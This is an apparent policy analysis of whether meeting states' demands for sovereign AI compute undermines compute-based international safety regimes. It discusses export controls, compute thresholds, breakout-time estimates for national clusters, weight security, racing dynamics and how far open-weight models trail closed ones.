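# Sovereign AI and compute-based safety regimes: whether meeting national demands weakens international control

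## What compute-based regimes control and what states are asking for

Many governments want their own AI computing clusters and models. Most proposals for international rules on dangerous AI depend on large-scale computing staying scarce, easy to detect and in few hands. Would meeting these governments' demands undo such rules, or would refusing them do so?

Sovereign AI means AI computing or models that a state controls and that no foreign government or company can switch off. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute-based safety regime is a set of rules that controls dangerous AI by counting, locating, licensing or limiting compute. No such international agreement is in force in December 2026, but governments have separately built some of its parts for their own reasons, and those parts already affect which states can have a national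 computing cluster.

### Why the rules take hold of compute

A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them has the model. The methods behind it spread through papers and through engineers who change jobs. Chips can't be copied like files, because each one has to be manufactured, shipped, and then housed and powered in a building, and officials can count them at any of those points.

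Few firms design these chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists Nvidia as the supplier of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for 45 percent of infrastructure projects as of its August 2026 update. The other chip designers on its chart are AMD, Intel and Cerebras, and all four companies are American. CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign compute project outside China that uses no US technology in the near term. The US government can therefore attach conditions to most of the world's supply through its authority over a handful of companies.

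Training also gathers the chips in one place. The largest runs keep tens of thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months and draw enough power to be easily noticed. National projects can be much smaller. SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model from scratch under a South Korean government programme, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to CNAS. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, and its training text ran to about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Developers measure training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per active weight per token, so reading the text once would take 6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest commercial runs are many times bigger.

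Control through compute may weaken. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) describes two trends that work against it. Capable models are moving from central sites that regulators can find onto small devices. Armed forces also use commercial clouds in their operations, which makes it harder to treat a data centre as a civilian building with a fixed purpose. He thinks rules on compute can survive both trends, but that frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability of the day) may not stay in a few identifiable places for long.

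### The parts of a regime, and which of them exist

The simplest part is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union has one in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and change the threshold. On the estimate above, A.X K1 used about a fifth of 10^25 FLOP.

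A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware pushes ordinary models above it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The United States set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 executive order, which it later rescinded. International thresholds exist only as proposals. Stauffacher's proposal would set the threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, add a test of demonstrated capability, and have a United Nations scientific panel review the number on a fixed schedule.

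Export licences apply earlier, before anyone trains a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted advanced chips since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions intermittently, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to ship advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to ship them anywhere for companies headquartered in China or another state under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have sorted all countries into tiers and controlled the export of certain model weights as well as chips, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

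In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, and in the same document closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Under the new test, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if that data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed states. Sites pooled over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its capacity between them. The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and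 Brazil to the countries that need licences. It exempts recipients with US headquarters, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exemption comes with monthly reporting.

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP near 15,800, so twelve million TPP is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays the same figure from TechCrunch. At their theoretical peak, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26, and real training runs fall well short of the peak. A Chinese company that rented the whole allowance at one site could train a model like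 A.X K1 within a few months but could not train a frontier model in useful time.

These controls serve national advantage and security. BIS (2026) says it aims to keep its existing restrictions on sensitive American technology from "be[ing] circumvented" through data centres in third countries. The test depends on the customer's nationality and does not limit what an American or allied company may train, however many chips it uses. An international safety agreement could adopt the same system of licences and customer checks, but it would need a different rule for deciding whom to stop.

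Registration, the third part, would give a government a record of which data centres on its territory hold which chips. Malaysia, where many such centres have been built, is planning a register. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported the plan on 12 November, and The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) described its limits. Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import, but only GPUs that fall under US export controls, so the register's scope would depend on Washington's list of chips rather than on a judgement about danger. The ministry in charge did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted by the newspaper was not surprised, because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, most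 had signed confidentiality agreements, and a landlord who provides only the building and power may not know who uses the machines. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

No international body has the right to enter an AI data centre and check what it trains. The closest thing in practice is a US export control officer in the Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US export rule, mentions that BIS keeps the officer there to work with local authorities against the diversion of sensitive goods. Such an officer can help find out whether chips are still where they should be, but it is harder to check what the chips compute.

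### What states are asking for

CNAS counts 185 sovereign AI projects in data to June 2026. Of these, 59 percent are infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers, GPU clusters and schemes that give researchers time on them), 32 percent are models, and 9 percent are national datasets or data-sharing platforms. The growth is also in infrastructure, where governments announced more projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

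Investment in sovereign AI is concentrated in fewer places than the announcements are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS cautions that these sums mix announced plans with money already spent, so they are a better guide to what governments intend than to the hardware they have.

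Even the large projects are starting late, because the United States and China already have most of the world's AI compute. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, puts the US share at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. CNAS puts their combined share at 90 percent. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the figures may share a source. CNAS uses data that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, before the rush of infrastructure projects in 2026.

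Many projects on the CNAS list would fail a strict test of sovereignty. CNAS counts any project with government backing, a tie to national strategic interests and material public investment. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, qualifies even though the American company Oracle operates it. SK Telecom's A.X K1 comes closer to passing the strict test. The company bought its own GPUs and released the model's weights publicly, so no foreign company can withdraw the model, but its successor will need new chips from the same American supplier. More than three fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April 2026.

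In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write that governments want sovereign AI for national security, economic competitiveness, models that reflect local language and law, and influence over international rules. They add that export controls have pushed governments towards domestic capability by showing them the danger of losing access to essential technology. They conclude that almost no country can fully control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data and applications. CSET likewise speaks of "partial sovereignty", as in India, which builds its own language models but runs much of its AI on American clouds and chips.

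*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a June 2026 workshop of Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, describes the aim as "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices in the national interest. In practice that means assured access to foreign models and hardware, with enough domestic capacity to fall back on if that access is cut off. The memo reports that large cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or out-of-control AI agents have not been central to these debates. This is a problem for anyone hoping to trade access for safety commitments, because most of the states seeking access do not yet see those commitments as benefiting them.

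Stauffacher divides "sovereign AI" into three claims. Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over compute, data centres and cloud services. He regards it as mainly about resilience and largely compatible with international coordination. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, which he thinks creates competition that can erode a country's incentive to accept outside limits. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content. He considers it the most direct source of fragmented regulation.

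Only the capability claim directly conflicts with a compute regime, because a state that trains frontier models will cross any sensible compute threshold. The regulatory claim mostly doesn't, because a country can write its own law on medical AI or political speech without changing how many chips anyone has. It creates a conflict only if the government treats foreign inspectors as an intrusion on its right to regulate.

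Stauffacher seems too relaxed about infrastructure. His view fits a regime that acts only on training runs above a threshold, since a cluster that answers queries for hospitals and ministries never comes near one. But a regime that depends on chips being scarce and on there being few sites to watch has to count that cluster, because the same GPUs could later train a model. Much then depends on the cluster's size, which the 59 percent figure doesn't show. The CNAS list includes thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi, but also a French research machine with 112 AMD processors that draws under 40 kilowatts and is too small to matter to a safety regime.

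### The answers a demand can get

Accommodation means letting a state acquire the AI capability it asks for, with or without conditions, and denial means withholding chips, model weights or model access. Many policies fall between the two.

At one end is unconditional supply, where the supplier keeps no control over what it has supplied. Since 19 November 2026, nobody has received US chips on quite those terms, because the data-centre rule applies to them in every country. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, come on nearly those terms, and their developers cannot recall them. Stauffacher cites Switzerland's Apertus and several leading Chinese models as examples. Governments already build on such models. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose their starting point use Llama, from the American company Meta.

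A supplier can also deliver chips and keep the power to cut off supply. Under the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies may receive advanced chips without a licence, while everyone else in the country still needs one. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that two Emirati firms on the list, G42 and Core42, lose that status automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again. Saudi Arabia has a weaker position because it holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, according to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM.

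Under verified national capability, the state owns the cluster or the model and lets outside inspectors check how it is used. International control then depends on those inspectors, and no government has yet made such an arrangement for AI.

States can instead own a facility jointly. Stauffacher argues that no single low- or middle-income country can pay for a frontier training run, and he recommends regional facilities modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Smaller projects are under way. Spanish bodies and the EU's joint supercomputing programme are funding Spain's 1HealthAI, which has a budget of about $97 million. The University of Cape Town is using an infrastructure grant of about $4 million to prepare a shared cluster for African universities. Both projects are far below frontier scale, so they show that states will share machines for research, but not whether they would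 share the most powerful ones.

Concentrated access gives states even less ownership. A few sites develop the most capable models, and other states are guaranteed use of them. The Stanford memo discusses a version in which the United States offers assured access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, such a bargain is most likely with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. The weakness of concentrated access is that other states must trust the guarantor, and that trust suffered when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

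Export licensing can also be more or less strict. BIS used to presume that it would deny licences for certain chips bound for China. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the maker's shipments of that product to US customers, and a requirement that recipients run checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.

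### The nuclear vocabulary

Verified national capability and concentrated access both have a long history in nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Its other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, though according to Stauffacher much of the Global South considers this promise under-delivered. Most of the difficulty comes from enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the readily split isotope, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors use, and the same centrifuges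 can raise it to the roughly 90 percent suited to a bomb. Reprocessing dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out its plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a weapon. A state with either kind of plant has latency, meaning that it could quickly make something prohibited but has not done so. Its breakout time is how long it would need after deciding to make it. Japan has built both kinds of plant and placed them under safeguards, while most countries with reactors have neither and buy their fuel from a few foreign suppliers.

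## How national clusters could weaken control

A national AI cluster raises the same worry as a national uranium enrichment plant. Even if it is lawful and open to inspectors, its owner is closer to prohibited activity than a state that buys the service abroad. The case against accommodating demands for national clusters has four premises. First, more sites mean more chances of a violation. Second, large lawful clusters shorten breakout time, the time a state would need to move from permitted to prohibited activity. Third, the weights of a powerful model are easier to steal when more organisations hold them. Fourth, more developers mean more racing and more governments that would have to agree to any later tightening of the rules.

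### The number of sites

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above some threshold, and each site that could host such a run has a 2 percent chance per year of a violation that inspectors miss. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one undetected violation per year across n sites is 1 − 0.98^n. That is about 10 percent for five sites and 64 percent for fifty.

Nobody has measured the 2 percent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up, both across sites and over time. Five sites running for ten years carry the same 64 percent risk as fifty sites running for one year, and a regime with only five sites would more likely than not miss a violation within seven years. Any regime therefore has to be able to survive a few undetected violations, however few sites it allows.

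The calculation also assumes that sites cheat independently, but an international crisis or a flaw in the monitoring equipment could affect many of them at once. Suppose nobody cheats in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each site has a 20 percent chance of cheating undetected. Each site's average is still 2 percent a year. Going from five sites to fifty now raises the yearly chance of at least one violation only from about 7 percent to 10 percent. But it raises the expected number of violations in the bad year from one to ten, and an agreement that could survive one violation might collapse after ten at once.

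Sites also differ in risk. If five of the fifty have a 2 percent chance and the other forty-five only 0.1 percent, perhaps because they are too small to break the rule in a reasonable time, the total is 14 percent instead of 64. But if an unreliable owner runs one site with a 30 percent chance, adding just four sites at 2 percent brings the total to 35 percent, more than twenty sites at 2 percent would produce, so who owns the sites can matter more than how many there are.

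Some planned sites would be supervised. The EU wants to co-finance up to seven large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, sets out preliminary, non-binding rules for them. Operators would have to screen their users and get EuroHPC JU's approval before serving high-risk customers from outside a list of like-minded countries. Officials from the Commission and the paying states would oversee the sites. The rules cover who the users are, not how large a model they train, but a secret training run would have to get past more people than at a private site.

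It is also unclear what counts as one site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing its single campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) adds that some facilities would be underground, and that splitting clusters can slow training because large runs work best when the chips sit close together. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, but the same government would decide whether to cheat. By contrast, a Nordic and Baltic bid for EU money would put four governments in charge of parts of one project. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes one gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

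The strongest reason to doubt the site argument is the number of sites that already exist. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, and estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (range 30 to 78 percent). If each site independently had a 2 percent annual chance of a missed violation, 96 sites would give an 86 percent chance of at least one each year. Adding all seven gigafactories would raise that to 88 percent. An argument for concentration therefore has to include reducing the number of American sites that can train frontier models, because the comparison between five sites and fifty matters only after that reduction.

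### Breakout time

Breakout time for a training run is the compute threshold divided by the cluster's useful speed. A chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if a real training run gets 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 289 days on 10,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000. A state with the larger cluster could decide to break the rules and finish the run before the other members had agreed on a response.

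Both inputs are debatable. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice the speed in the example, so a developer that trained well in 8-bit could halve both times. But 40 percent may be too high. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in 8-bit, and if the training took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as estimated earlier, it achieved between a fifth and a third of its chips' 16-bit peak. At a quarter of the peak, 10,000 chips would need about 460 days. Because the A.X K1 estimate is rough, 460 days is not necessarily a better figure than 289, but it is a reason to think 289 could be too low as well as too high.

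These times also cover only the final training run. A developer needs data, engineers and smaller trial runs beforehand, and further training afterwards to make the model useful. SK Telecom's 73-day training run was part of a project that lasted about four months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time an actor would need for such steps as an open research question. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. Uranium enrichment is easier to predict because anyone who knows the number and type of centrifuges can calculate their output. Two states with identical clusters could be months apart in AI because one has a more experienced team.

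A government would also have to take the chips away from other work, and customers would notice if a national cluster stopped answering their queries for a month. But industry experts cited in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* say that the EU's technical requirements split a gigafactory's computing equally between training models and running them. If a government diverted only the training half of a 100,000-chip site, it would need 58 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and customers using the other half would notice nothing.

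None of this removes the gap between a month and most of a year. A state without chips would need even longer, since it must first buy, smuggle or learn to make them. The premise holds for big clusters, but how much it matters depends on how long the other members need to notice a run and act on it.

### Copies of the weights

Every data centre that serves a model needs a copy of its weights, and a thief has to break into only one data centre to steal them. National clusters could add copies if a state trained a powerful model of its own and guarded it badly, or if a foreign company placed its model on a cluster there to serve local customers.

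So far, thieves have had little to gain from stealing the models that states train themselves. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez 2024), an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists model projects in seven places from Japan to the Emirates, all of which had released their models openly or intended to. Chavez explains that an open model spreads a national language more cheaply, gives the country a substitute if foreign companies cut it off, and earns it influence abroad.

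The models were also small. Singapore's first SEA-LION models had 3 to 7 billion weights and were trained on 980 billion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, training the 7-billion-weight model took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of 10^26. National projects have grown since then. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 efforts to train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. It describes all of them as below the frontier.

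Openness stops being reassuring if a national model becomes dangerous, because an open release gives the weights to everyone at once, which is worse than a theft that gives them to one buyer. Barnett and Scher expect that, without stronger rules, developers will openly release highly capable models, which they think would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance in making biological weapons. A government that trained near the frontier and kept releasing its models openly would be a larger problem for a safety regime than one with poor security.

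Foreign models running on national clusters are the more immediate concern. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a site near Abu Dhabi where OpenAI uses chips that probably belong to the Emirati company G42. The EU's gigafactories could also take large foreign cloud companies as customers and give them control over their own share of the machines. The gigafactories' planned services include access to proprietary models. Frontier model weights could therefore reach several more countries even if none of those states trains a frontier model itself.

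American developers already keep their models' weights in other companies' data centres, however. Epoch AI's table of sites lists Anthropic as a user of data centres that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack. A national cluster would add another owner, which may be a government with an intelligence service and the power to seize equipment, unlike an American cloud company. But guaranteeing other states access to a few developers' models would create the same exposure if the guarantee included running them on local machines. The risk to weights is therefore an argument against hosting any frontier model abroad, whoever trained it.

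### Racing and vetoes

Frazier's Lawfare article *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025) makes the best-known form of the racing argument. He separates strong sovereignty, in which a country draws its data, compute, talent and energy only from domestic sources, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of them. He thinks strong sovereignty hands AI to the security establishment, because governments that see AI as a matter of national security route its development through approved institutions with clearances, and because the cost of large clusters favours state-backed firms with defence ties. He argues that military projects then take money and staff that could have gone to medicine or education, and that other governments respond in kind, so countries that wanted protection from a hostile race end up creating one.

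Frazier also predicts that weak sovereignty won't last. Any reliance on foreign chips or energy looks like a vulnerability once AI matters to national power, and politicians will press to end it. He was writing about military competition, not compute thresholds, but a government that believes it is in a race has reasons to hurry its safety tests and to refuse any limit that its rivals might evade.

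The more favourable accounts of sovereign AI don't reply to Frazier directly, but they dispute his starting point. Participants in the Stanford FSI workshop widely saw complete self-sufficiency as unfeasible, and the workshop memo adds that sovereignty may increasingly serve to deter suppliers from cutting a country off. Many of the uses that governments care about may need only "good enough" AI, which gives them no reason to pursue frontier models. The memo also reports that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. Chavez, writing five months before Frazier, found that very few governments building AI infrastructure mentioned defence or intelligence in public, although he assumed that they had such aims in the background. He also co-authored the CNAS index, so the two sources are not independent.

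The CNAS data support both sides. Most sovereign projects have a foreign partner, which is weak sovereignty in Frazier's terms. But about half of the projects CNAS added after January 2026 had no disclosed foreign partner, a shift in the direction he predicted. Those projects may still rely on foreign suppliers that public documents don't mention.

His remedies don't support denial either. He blames part of the turn to strong sovereignty on the AI Diffusion Rule, because it showed most of the world that Washington might ration chips. He proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 percent, into independent endowments for public-interest AI. He also proposes tiered agreements under which states share technology by default and must justify withholding it. Members that accepted more transparency and regular inspections would get more advanced capabilities,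 including preferential access to scarce chips. These agreements would accommodate national demands with conditions, which comes close to verified national capability.

Racing pressure also depends on how far behind competitors are. A laboratory in San Francisco has little reason to hurry because a company in Seoul has trained a model with a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures, and the state project that worries them is American. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of war as high if the US government races for dominance. Smaller national projects could still feed a race if they got close enough to convince the leaders that their lead was at risk.

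National clusters could make limits harder to tighten later if every state with a cluster has a veto. Suppose members want to lower the threshold, and each of these states would agree with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. Five states would all agree 59 percent of the time, but twenty would do so only 12 percent of the time. Supplying clusters can also make states more reluctant to agree, because a state without large clusters loses little by voting for a stricter limit, while one that has just spent billions on a cluster may have to leave it idle.

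But not every state that owns a cluster needs a veto. Only a state able to train the prohibited model can wreck an agreement by refusing it, and the others can be outvoted or left out without much danger. Chavez adds that states which build AI gain expertise and a direct stake in how the world governs it, and such states may take safety rules more seriously than others do. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, before they need it. A supplier could make accepting such a system a condition of selling chips, which would secure the buyer's consent before the buyer had anything to lose. The supplier has less to bargain with once the chips have arrived.

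### How large the national clusters are

Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's total speed. The largest site in its directory in late November 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with just over 1 million. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table below applies the breakout formula to these sites and to national ones, assuming that every chip works on a single run and delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second.

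| Cluster | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Running | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days | Epoch AI |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | Running | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days | Epoch AI |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | Under construction | 250,000 | 12 days | Epoch AI |
| EU large gigafactory, expanded | Planned | 100,000 | 29 days | EuroHPC JU |
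| EU large gigafactory, first phase | Out to tender | 40,000 | 72 days | EuroHPC JU |
| EU medium gigafactory, first phase | Out to tender | 25,000 | 116 days | EuroHPC JU |
| IndiaAI Mission | Plan of 2024 | 10,000 | 289 days | Chavez |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Running | about 10,000 | 289 days | CNAS |
| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | Running since 2024 | about 3,000 | 2.6 years | Chavez |
| SK Telecom's cluster for A.X K1 | Run complete | 1,536 | 5.2 years | CNAS |

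These times are rough estimates. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, and that a data centre may divide its chips among many jobs. The Abu Dhabi figure counts each of the cloud's 4,000 Blackwell chips as about two and a half H100s.

The Asian entries are probably too low for the countries as a whole. The Indian and Japanese figures date from 2024, and Japan is one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index, so bigger clusters than ABCI 3.0 are likely to exist or be on the way. South Korean companies may also own more chips than SK Telecom used for one model. India's government has been approving private suppliers to provide GPUs instead of building one machine, so its 10,000 chips need not be in one place. The 289-day figure is for a single cluster,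 and breakout would take longer with chips in several cities connected by ordinary networks.

Europe's gigafactories don't exist yet. The EU's call for tenders opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November, which has since moved to 4 February 2027 for medium sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), and to 30 December for large ones, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). EuroHPC JU expects sites to start operating within 18 months of selection in early 2027, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so the first could open in the second half of 2028. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives the same range of sizes as the June slides. Epoch AI projects that Meta's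 Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and a large gigafactory opening at its minimum size would have about 1 percent of that.

It is less certain that the EU gigafactories will expand to 75,000 or 100,000 chips than that they will be built. The EU has secured €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, or €1 billion in total. Another €4 billion for the second phase depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not agreed. Industry experts cited by Fakti.bg say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and that about 30 percent of demand is for training and 70 percent for running models. A half-empty gigafactory would be a commercial failure, and a government could divert its idle chips without disrupting other users.

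The United Arab Emirates is the exception. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half. The National reports that the first 200 megawatts should start in 2026, but that outsiders cannot tell how far construction has got and that everything after the first gigawatt is still only a plan. Even the first stage would be by far the largest national cluster in the table. But the UAE's control over it is incomplete, because OpenAI is its user and it depends on American chips that the US government can cut off.

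Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, compared with 220,000 for the minimum first phases of all seven gigafactories combined. Nusajaya is a commercial project, so a policy of refusing national clusters would not have affected it. The site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days if its operator gave every chip to one customer.

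### Which clusters can cross a threshold

Whether a national cluster weakens control depends mostly on whether it could cross the threshold before anyone could respond. The breakout formula also gives the largest cluster that allows a given warning time. To get at least 90 days' warning of a 10^26 FLOP run, a regime could allow a state up to about 32,000 H100-equivalents. For a year's warning, the limit would be about 8,000. The 750 or so H100s that BIS allows Chinese customers at a foreign site are far below either limit.

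ABCI 3.0 and the cluster behind A.X K1 are far below the stricter limit, and so is Denmark's Gefion, which has 1,528 H100s according to Chavez. Fifty more machines of that size would barely change the chance of a violation, because none could train a prohibited model within a year. A thief would find few model weights there that weren't already free to download, and it would do little harm if any one owner refused to accept a lower threshold. The Abu Dhabi cloud and India's 2024 plan are slightly above the 8,000 limit. A medium gigafactory in its first phase would give between 90 days and a year of warning, and a large one would give less than 90 days. Stargate UAE and the expanded gigafactories exceed both limits, and for them the first two premises hold in full.

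A limit on cluster size would need regular revision. Owners replace old chips with faster ones, a state can connect several permitted clusters, and the 10^26 threshold is useful only while training compute predicts what a model can do. The limit also would not stop a state from running or adapting a dangerous model that somebody else trained, which takes far fewer chips than training one. With those caveats, supplying a government with 5,000 chips for its hospitals, universities and language models would do little to weaken a threshold-based agreement. With 100,000 chips, a government could reach the threshold in about a month, so a supplier could safely agree to that request only if inspectors could detect a prohibited run within days.

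## How much delay denial buys

Refusing a government a large cluster improves safety only if that government would not soon get the dangerous capability another way. The delay from denial is the time between frontier models reaching a capability and the denied state obtaining it by another route. For most governments, the easiest other route is an open-weight model, which needs no export licence.

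Denial can achieve at most that delay, and often achieves less. A government that uses a frontier model on the developer's servers has the capability on the day of release, so cutting off its access imposes the whole delay. A government that receives chips still has to train a model, and because the national efforts CNAS counted are all below the frontier, it can often download a better model than the one it is training. Denying it chips limits how many copies of the downloaded model it can run, but does little to delay the capability.

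China is different because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so slowing them down also slows every state that relies on their releases.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI has one of the shortest estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, puts the lag at about three months in October 2025. The four-month figure may understate the gap, because the same 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

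The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. The model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance and included some non-public ones. On one of the non-public tests, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to the ECI, Epoch AI's estimate would rise from four months to nearly eight.

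Cyberattack is the best-measured dangerous capability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks and just under seven months earlier on a simulated attack against a company network. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI adds that the result covers only cyber skills, and that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

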